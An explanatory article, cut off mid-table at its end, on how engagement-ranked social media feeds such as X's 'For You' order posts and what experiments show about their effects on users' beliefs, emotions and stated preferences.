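# How engagement-ranked feeds shape beliefs about what is normal, possible and deserved

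## What a recommendation feed is, and what is claimed about it

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media app shows a user, in an order that the app's software sets. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all have one. Their software usually estimates how likely each user is to watch, click, like, reply to or share each available post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates near the top. Computer scientists call such software a recommender system. Because far more posts are available than anyone has time for, the order largely determines which ones a person sees.

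Critics say that this ordering changes how users think other people live, which lives they think are open to them, and what they feel they have a right to expect. Some go further and call it manipulation. Platform companies answer that ranking gives people more of what they already want.

### From newest first to predicted order

Early social networks worked by subscription. Users chose accounts to follow, and their feeds showed whatever those accounts posted. Reshare buttons then let users pass posts on to their own followers, so feeds also began to carry posts from strangers. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that "chronological feed" usually means this second arrangement, with posts and reshares from followed accounts shown newest first. Experiments usually use this kind of feed as the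 comparison.

Newest-first feeds became harder to use as people followed more accounts. By 2010 Facebook had partly replaced that order with a hand-written formula that gave weight to close contacts and certain formats, such as photos, as well as to how recent a post was. Machine learning later replaced the formula. In 2013 the median Facebook user had about 1,500 stories available each day and saw about 300 of them, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* In 2016 Instagram announced that it would also rank posts by predicted interest, telling users in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* that they were missing 70 percent of their feeds on average. Twitter made the same change that year.

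Those changes mostly reordered posts from accounts that users had chosen. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, made following almost irrelevant. Its For You page picks, from videos across the app, the ones it predicts a user will most want to see next. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then moved both apps the same way. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case that Meta won, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on content from friends. They spend most of the rest on recommended short videos from strangers. This matters for any argument about beliefs because feeds that in 2010 showed a skewed sample of the lives of people the user knew now show a sample of strangers selected by prediction.

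Facebook users can still tap "Following" to see posts from the accounts they follow in the older, chronological order, as Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains, but the ranked feed opens first.

### What counts as engagement

Engagement means recorded behaviour towards a post, such as watching, clicking, liking, replying or sharing. Companies rank by it partly because every post leaves a record of what the user did with it, while no one can measure how showing a single post affects the user's satisfaction over the next year or the company's revenue. Companies also have a commercial reason, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, because they can sell advertisers the attention that long sessions, frequent interaction and return visits represent.

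Platforms rank content using different behaviours. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) listed liking, clicking, commenting and sharing among the main factors in Facebook's ranking. YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects a person to watch. It ranked them by clicks until 2012, when it switched because misleading thumbnails had become so common. Meta also predicts how likely a user is to scroll past a post, so even a person who never presses a button gives the system data.

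These predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a user engages with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. The systems do better in the aggregate, at finding posts that will hold the attention of many people or suit a particular niche. The method does not require the software to understand anyone's state of mind.

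### The claim as a chain

In December 2025 a group of Australian Independent Members of Parliament (2025) wrote to the communications minister that feeds favour posts that provoke outrage, fear and anger, and that this normalises misogyny and polarises the public. They wrote that the algorithms "do not just reflect society, they shape it". The government has since acted on part of this complaint. In *My feed, My Way*, Albanese and Wells announced a draft law that would require platforms to ask users whether they want personalised recommendations in their default feed. The bill was before parliament by mid-October 2026, according to BriefTea's *Australia Bill Would Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms*, a digest of the BBC's report. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. Constantin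 (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replied that less time on the platform is what the bill's supporters hope for.

The dispute is hard to settle as it stands, because the charge against feeds joins four separate claims:

1. Ranking changes what people see.
2. What people see changes what they believe.
3. The changed beliefs affect how people feel or act.
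4. The whole process amounts to manipulation, roughly meaning influence that works around a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the definition.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews a study in which Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds but detected no change in their attitudes. A belief can also change without consequences. A student may come to think that nearly everyone at her university drinks, but still not drink because she dislikes it. And a changed belief can alter someone's life without manipulation. A teenager who comes across a surgeon's videos, learns what the training involves and applies to medical school has responded to good information in an ordinary way, even though a ranking system showed him the videos.

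A feed can also harm people without changing their beliefs. A video about a dying parent may badly upset someone whose own parent has just died without changing any of her opinions. We can therefore infer little about distress from evidence that feeds do not change attitudes, or about attitudes from evidence of distress.

"Reflect" and "shape" are also less opposed than the politicians' sentence suggests. Ranking responds to what users do, while users and the people who make posts adapt to what ranking rewards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it is a false choice to blame either Twitter's users for being too negative or its algorithm for rewarding negativity. A feed may start from users' existing tastes and still change them over some months. Researchers cannot yet observe most of these feedback loops, partly because companies give them little access.

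### Three kinds of belief

The second claim covers beliefs of very different sorts, and the differences affect what counts as evidence.

"Most people my age drink" is a belief about what is normal. A good survey can show whether it is true, so a researcher can measure how far someone's estimate is off. A feed might push that estimate up because people film parties but rarely film an evening at home. If party videos also get more engagement, ranking increases that imbalance.

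"Someone like me could become a surgeon" is a belief about what is possible. The success rates of people with similar grades and backgrounds are relevant evidence, but they do not settle the question, because the belief itself affects the outcome. A student who thinks she cannot become a surgeon will not apply. A feed could help her by showing a path that nobody in her town has taken. It could also mislead her about the odds, since people who failed are less likely to post about it.

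"I am owed better than this" is a belief about what a person deserves. It usually combines a comparison, of which a feed can supply many, with a judgement about fairness that no measurement can refute. A nurse who learns from a video that hospitals elsewhere pay much more for the same work may grow resentful, and the resentment may be justified. Researchers can find out whether a feed makes people feel short-changed, but whether the feeling is mistaken is partly a moral question. A rise in grievance therefore doesn't by itself prove that the feed has distorted people's beliefs.

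### How researchers test the claim

The strongest method for showing cause is the randomised experiment. Researchers assign people to different feeds at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a later difference between them larger than chance would explain is due to the feed. Twitter created a very large experiment of this kind in 2016, when it introduced ranking but kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared that group, nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

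Even in this design, people on the chronological feed saw posts that people on the ranked feed had found and reshared, which made the two groups more alike. Huszár and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the effect of ranking. A related problem affects any experiment that changes the feed for only some users. As Constantin points out, professional accounts post in volume because ranking rewarded them for it, and they continue to do so when one person's ranking is turned off. Such an experiment can show what happens to an individual who changes feeds, but not what would happen if everyone did.

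Researchers can audit a feed without the company's help by opening test accounts, giving each a fixed pattern of behaviour and recording what the app serves. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) operated accounts on X. Each account had a political leaning before its first session and browsed both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Audits are good evidence on whether ranking changes what people see, but they can't measure effects on belief or wellbeing, because test accounts have neither. The accounts' scripted habits may also differ from those of any real user.

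Correlational surveys are cheaper and much more common. Researchers ask people how much they use an app and how they feel or what they believe, then check whether the answers are correlated. If heavy users are unhappier, the app may be making them unhappy, but it is equally possible that unhappy people scroll more, or that something else, such as a bad year at school, causes both. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

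Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers often report results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. For many traits, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If answers on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction average 6, with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.2 points, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move the same person to about the 69th.

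An average effect of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. Those are very different results for anyone worried about vulnerable users. A finding of "no effect" usually means that any effect was too small for the study to detect.

### Amplification and its baselines

Amplification is the extra exposure that a post gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline. Huszár and colleagues used the chronological feed as the baseline and calculated

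amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the post ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw it − 1) × 100%.

If 3 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second saw a post, its amplification is 50 percent. Zero amplification means equal reach, and 200 percent means three times the reach. Ranking raised the reach of every major party studied in seven countries, though unevenly. In Canada, amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives.

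Yet when the same researchers measured amplification for each politician separately, party made no detectable difference. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose there are two parties with two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200, an amplification of 100 percent. In the first party, the two politicians shared the same 100 readers before ranking and have entirely separate audiences afterwards, so the party's total reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 percent. In the second, they had separate readers before and share the same 200 afterwards, so the party's total reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero.

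Changing the baseline changes the answer even more. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced accounts saw. By that measure, an author whom X boosted equally for everybody would show no amplification. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) used the median user as its baseline, so half of all users count as amplified whatever the software does. The philosophical essay *Lecture II* (2024) argues that amplification is hard to define precisely for this reason, and adds that following an account also amplifies it, even without an algorithm.

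A chronological feed is biased towards whoever posts most. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models exposure on such a feed as proportional to the number of posts, so a shop posting twenty times a day takes up 140 times as much room as a friend who posts once a week. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes Mosseri making the same complaint, that brands and publishers fill the feed and drown out friends. Mosseri has an interest in saying so, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which compared both kinds of timeline for the same Twitter users, also found the chronological one more open to spam. A ranked feed usually also adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a difference between the two feeds may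 come from the wider pool of posts rather than their order.

When studying beliefs about what is normal, it may be better to compare a ranked feed with life outside the app than with a chronological feed. If people mostly post their parties, a chronological feed also makes drinking look more common than it is. Ranking could add nothing to that exaggeration, giving an amplification score of zero, and users would still overestimate how common drinking is.

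## How an engagement score orders posts

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, the app gathers posts it might show, predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each one, combines the predictions into a score, and then filters and rearranges the results. X's "For You" feed is useful to study because the company publishes much of the code behind it. X (2026) described these steps in a release on 15 May 2026. A release on 13 August added the weights that the live system gives its predictions, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot. The most recent update came in early December 2026.

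Other companies' systems look similar. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Its software narrows billions of videos to several million, scores each one for the user, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone.

### Gathering candidates

X draws candidate posts from two pools, one of recent posts from accounts the user follows and one of posts from everybody else. The second pool is so large that the software has to discard most of it quickly. One neural network turns the user's past behaviour into a list of numbers (an embedding), and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, with a higher total meaning a closer match.

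Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first tracking cooking and the second football. For a user at (0.9, 0.1), a recipe at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A match report at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18, so the recipe would go through and the match report probably wouldn't. Real lists are far longer. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for.

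X then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. It also removes posts more than 48 hours old, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), a Russian report on the August release (Antipov, 2026).

### Predicting what the user will do

A second model uses the user's history to estimate the probability that they will take each of about 15 actions on a candidate post. Most of these are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post or following its author. Four are signs of displeasure: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system, and now relies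 on this model almost entirely to determine relevance.

X designed the model to score each post independently of the others in its batch, which also lets the company store and reuse scores. But this means that the scoring stage doesn't account for the overall mix of posts. A user who is likely to watch one video about a frightening illness may be about as likely to watch each of twenty others, and each gets a high score separately.

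### Weighting and adding

The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

An invented example shows how much the order of posts depends on the weights. Post A is a photo of a neighbour's new puppy. The user has a 10 percent chance of liking it and a 1 percent chance of replying. Post B is a complaint that dog owners have ruined the local park. The user has a 4 percent chance of liking it and a 5 percent chance of replying.

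| | Post A (puppy) | Post B (complaint) | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | A |
| Like 1, reply 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 | B |

The posts and the user are the same in both rows. The order flips once a reply counts for more than one and a half likes.

In X's August release, Antipov found these weights among others:

| Predicted action | Weight |
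|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. When the weights came out, many people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that a rare action needs a large weight for its tiny probability to affect the score at all. According to X, the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. At those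 averages, the chance of a report lowers the score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

The negative weights still matter a good deal. With X's August weights for likes and replies, the puppy scores 0.10 and the complaint scores 0.27, so the complaint comes first. But if the user is 0.4 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on the complaint than on the puppy, the complaint loses about 0.17 and the puppy moves back to the top. The formula can therefore push down posts that people dislike, but only if they use a button to say so. If someone argues under a post for twenty minutes and never taps "not interested", the formula scores that activity as if they had enjoyed the post.

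X changes the weights often. In the code that Twitter published in March 2023, a reply counted for 27 times as much as a like, according to the personal site *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. By August 2026, it counted for 10 times as much. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the weight on "not interested" has since become more negative in four steps, reaching −55.72, and that the weight on a like is now 0.708. Mick is an X user who goes through each release with the help of the AI model Claude, so these figures are less certain than the August ones. However, the weights Mick gives for mutes, blocks and reports match Antipov's.

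### Why a provocative post can win

A company may put a high weight on replies because it wants people to talk to each other. The complaint about dog owners then ranks higher because people reply to things they object to, even though the formula has no term for anger. The same weight would also raise a post asking if anyone knows a good plumber. Whether a ranking system favours provocation therefore depends largely on what its users reply to, and we can infer little about it from the intentions of the people who set the weights.

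Facebook's change of weights in 2018 is the best-known case. That January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later leaked internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which published the weights in 2021. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. According to the documents, company researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative.

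Facebook later undid part of this. The Washington Post reported, also from leaked documents, that every emoji reaction, including the angry face, had counted as much as five likes since 2017. Facebook cut the angry face to four likes in 2018, then to zero in September 2020, after its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Its staff found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active on the site.

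### Filtering and reordering

X adjusts the ranking after it scores the posts. It lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so that one account cannot fill the feed, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Another component then reorders the posts so that adjacent ones are less similar. Spacing similar posts out partly fixes the problem of twenty illness videos, but it does not limit how many a user sees in a week.

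New posts from small accounts get some help. The August settings include a target position of around fifteenth or sixteenth in the feed for posts that are less than a day old, have up to 1,000 views and come from accounts with up to 1,000 followers. Mick puts the follower limit at 50,000 by December. Without a step like this, the system would have little evidence about how people respond to unknown authors, and so little basis for showing their posts.

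Safety filters run last. X labels posts for spam, malicious links, sexual content, graphic violence, hateful language and much else. Some labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but keep it out of strangers' feeds. Antipov points out that this would explain why people who post on X often complain that their regular audience still responds but new viewers have suddenly stopped arriving.

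### Language models in the ranking system

X now predicts users' actions with a model that has the design of Grok-1, a language model of the kind behind chatbots, which Elon Musk's company xAI released openly. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. X's ranker predicts what a user will do with a new post, based on what they have liked, replied to and shared. The ranker resembles a chatbot in its engineering, but it does not assess whether a post would be good for someone to read, as a person or a chatbot might.

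X also uses AI to classify posts by content, and its May release included a service that detects spam, assigns posts to categories and enforces the platform's policies. According to Mick, X's Grok-based spam check began labelling posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click in November 2026. If a post is labelled as pushing for replies, its predicted replies are meant to stop counting towards its score. The December code looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed, but one switch is missing from the public version, so outsiders cannot confirm that the penalty is in force.

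A penalty like that would cut the score of the complaint about dog owners from 0.27 to 0.02 under the August weights. But the label is for posts that solicit replies ("Agree or disagree?"), and a sincere complaint doesn't do that, even if it makes people furious. X has also written, but not switched on, a 70 percent cut for posts from strangers that attract many reposts or link clicks relative to likes. Mick says the company calls this pattern "negativity". Its engineers evidently suspect that a post people pass on without liking may be popular for bad reasons.

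### What the published code leaves out

The weights and filters are public, including the 5 points a predicted reply counted for in August, but outsiders still can't calculate what a given person will see. X has released the code that trains and runs its prediction model, along with invented data and smaller configurations for people to experiment with. But outsiders can't check the live model's estimate of how likely a particular teenager is to reply to a particular video, because that estimate depends on what the model has learned from the behaviour of real users.

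Reading X's published code may not reveal whether its feed favours certain accounts. In an older system, someone who suspected bias could look for a rule that favoured those accounts. X says it has removed most such rules, so a bias could now lie in what the model has learned, which the code does not show. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also questions whether publishing part of the code will bring clarity, because the Grok model's role in prioritising posts is unclear. X's experiments also give different groups of users some different settings, so there may be no single "For You" algorithm to describe. Researchers still need test accounts and paired feeds to audit platforms, even when the code is open.

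### The system learns from behaviour it prompted

A ranking model is trained on records of how people responded to posts, and the system itself selected most of those posts. The records therefore contain little information about how people would have responded to other posts. If the model underestimates a man's interest in gardening, the system shows him few gardening videos and collects little data that could correct the estimate, so the estimate stays too low.

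Luo and colleagues studied what happened when a platform accidentally interrupted a cycle of this kind. In spring 2022 the Chinese short-video company recruited 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May it gave these clips a small bonus in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users:

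score = usual score + bonus

The bonus made a clip more likely to appear in a user's feed but didn't guarantee that it would, and it ended for each user after one clip had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of the users with the bonus to 100,000 users with the ordinary ranking. About 18 percent of those with the bonus received at least one reminder, compared with 2 percent of those with the ordinary ranking.

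The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When these users responded to the reminders, which starred celebrities, the system raised its estimate of their interest and recommended more celebrity videos, which kept them on the app. Because the company assigned users at random, we can be fairly confident that the campaign caused the increase. This explanation for it is less certain, since people might also have formed a habit of staying up. But one short bedtime reminder is unlikely to keep someone awake for weeks by itself, and the later recommendations did shift towards related videos.

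The campaign's designers wanted tired people to go to bed earlier, and nobody at the company decided to keep them up later. The ranking system used the campaign's message as another signal of what holds attention. Luo and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the system could then better estimate what these users liked to watch. On their account, the users already had this taste and the system detected it. Whether feeds also create new tastes is a harder question, particularly for systems that plan over many steps instead of predicting one response at a time.

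### Creators learn what gets reach

People who post also adapt to the ranking. Suppose a cook who usually shares recipes posts a rant about customers who don't tip. If the rant gets ten times her usual audience, she may well write another. After a few months her followers see more rants than recipes, even on a chronological feed, though her opinions may not have changed.

Creators can do this without seeing any code, since they can learn enough from the view counts on their own posts. The Polish party adjusted its posts years before the public knew Facebook's weights. Published code makes it easier. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned after the 2023 release that people could use the information to game the ranking. Two weeks after X's August 2026 release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians on how video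 uploads, chains of replies and penalties for links affect their promotion on X. Mick's thread includes a similar list for anyone who posts there. For instance, a reply from someone you follow who also follows you is worth 20 points, and a bookmark is worth nothing. X is trying to stop people from exploiting the formula in this way with new labels for posts that fish for replies.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined which kinds of accounts benefited from Twitter's ranking in February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the site and before he renamed it X. The study reused data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which had recorded the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans at the same moments. Most of these people leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched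 the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left.

Ranking concentrated attention on fewer accounts. The chronological feeds of these 376 people contained posts from about 22,900 accounts, and their ranked feeds from about 11,800. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Six of the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds belonged to news organisations, including the New York Times, the Associated Press and Fox News. In the ranked feeds, partisan commentators and joke accounts replaced all six in the top ten.

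Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones did, as right-leaning parties often had in Huszár and colleagues' earlier experiment. But accounts also gained more if they posted more agitating material, or if Musk, the platform's owner, replied to them or shared their posts. When Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, Musk's attention and whether the account was verified, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. Ranking may therefore have rewarded Musk's attention and a way of posting that was more common on the right at the time, rather than conservative opinions themselves. Accounts that posted more often about politics tended to lose reach.

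These are correlations. Accounts that agitate may differ from calmer ones in ways nobody measured, and an account that became angrier would not necessarily gain. The data also cover a little over two weeks, too short a period to show whether anyone changed style in response to the ranking. The Polish party's estimate is more direct evidence of such a change, though it is only one team's account of its own behaviour. The incentive has probably grown since 2023, because the platform later began paying people for popular posts.

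## What people click and what they say they want

Platform companies defend ranked feeds by saying that the feeds give people what they want. The usual evidence is behaviour, such as Mosseri's report that people engage less with chronological feeds. Yet many people regret the time they spend on these apps, which would be strange if they had spent it on things they wanted, so the defence depends on what "want" means.

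Suppose a woman in bed at midnight watches a video of two neighbours screaming at each other over a fence, and then watches four more like it. Her behaviour suggests that she wants such videos, which economists call a revealed preference. If the app asked whether she wanted more, she might say no, and that answer would be her stated preference. If she thought about it carefully the next day, she might remember that the videos cheered her up after a bad shift but also kept her up an extra hour, and decide that one or two a night would be about right. That decision would be her reflective preference.

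A ranking system has a huge number of records of what people do, far fewer survey answers, and almost no evidence of what people want after careful thought. Researchers often use survey answers as a stand-in for these reflective preferences, though people can answer a survey as thoughtlessly as they click. Some behaviour is also deliberate, as someone may think for a while before following an account.

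### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders to compare the effects of using two kinds of preference. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then used the answers to train models that could predict both for a new person. Another 6,488 people reacted to 42 of the articles, and the software recommended each of them one of the remaining ten, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random.

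The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Fifty-two percent of those given the "actual" pick chose to read it, compared with 40 percent of those given the "ideal" pick. Everyone then had to read their recommended article. On seven-point scales, readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52), but the "ideal" articles left them feeling better off (3.91 against 3.20) and more satisfied that they had spent their time well (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the "ideal" service.

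The "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. People who read about the scandal did enjoy it more, so defenders of engagement ranking are right that people like what they click on. Critics are also right that, by those readers' own account, something else would have done them more good. The experiment involved only one article per person, so it can't show whether people would keep opening an app that gave them finance tips every day.

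### How a well-meaning platform could get it wrong

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could mistake what its users click for what they want even if it cared only about their happiness, and not about the advertising that critics often blame. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

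Their mathematical model treats each user as two selves looking at the same series of posts. The impulsive self reacts first. If a post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
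- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average the reflective self wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts. After that the user is stuck until a post fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Those extra posts are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each. So, for a user who opens the app,

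posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user stays away if the posts would have negative value to them. The platform can observe how many posts the user sees but not their value to the user.

For example, a user with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 wants to see five posts, each worth 1 more to him than whatever else he would be doing. The platform then tries two changes, one that makes the posts interesting for longer and one that makes them more moreish.

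| | Posts he wanted | Extra posts | Posts seen | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five posts to nine. A company that tested them on random groups of users would see the same increase in engagement from each, even though one nearly doubled the feed's value to the user and the other removed most of it.

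If the company kept making the feed more moreish, he would eventually see ten posts per visit and gain nothing from them, and any further increase would make him stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks at the point where the app is worth nothing to the user. They suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

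In practice a gripping post may also be a better one. In another of their examples, value and moreishness rise together, so more engagement is good for the user up to a point and bad beyond it. Posts can also hold people's interest for longer while giving them less, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all its posts are about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best it can do for users. The companies' defence could therefore be true of some apps but not others. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could check whether it holds by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the platform's posts are probably valuable but also hard to stop watching.

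The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. It also assumes that users can accurately judge what an average visit will be worth and would stay away from a feed that left them worse off overall, so a feed can waste their time but can't do them net harm. Real people misjudge this, or keep an app because their friends use it. The posts in the model also don't change in response to what the user does. This may be why Kleinberg and colleagues expect break reminders to shorten sessions on very moreish feeds, whereas the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied made people stay longer.

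### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested for this gap on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American adults who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author was expressing, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

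Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24. In the ranked feed, 46 percent of political tweets attacked the author's opponents, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

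Reading the ranked tweets made people angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and lowered their opinion of the other side (by 0.17). It also made them slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had predicted less anger, sadness and anxiety, because they assumed that Twitter tested whether its feeds brought people back, and that people would come back to a feed that made them feel good.

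Participants said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own experiments found that ranking keeps people on the site for longer. They wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Ranking presumably did better with other topics, so the companies' defence looks weakest for politics and may be fair for football or recipes.

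Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it contained fewer attacks. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and attacks came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Twitter's ranking had shown people somewhat more from their opponents than the chronological feed did (16 percent of political tweets, compared with 11 percent). Giving people what they ask for may therefore produce a calmer feed that seldom shows them anyone who disagrees with them.

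A small adjustment avoided most of this. Many tweets had tied ratings, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without attacks, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side. The choice of tweets was very limited, and Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them. Some participants might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The increase in tweets from people's own side may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference made people see less from their own racial or religious group.

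### Comparing feeds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with its users' broader values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, matched to the national population by ethnicity, gender and party, rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, societal security and protecting nature. A language model identified which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers then looked at which posts from followed accounts X was more likely to put in the "For You" feed.

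They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and 0 if their orders are unrelated. People's own values matched those expressed by the accounts they followed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' own values and those X amplified was −0.15, so ranking tended to favour what people said mattered less to them. Posts about following rules, societal security and tradition gained the most, and posts about caring and dependability lost the most.

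The mismatch was larger for Democrats. The table also shows how well people's values matched those in the posts they liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
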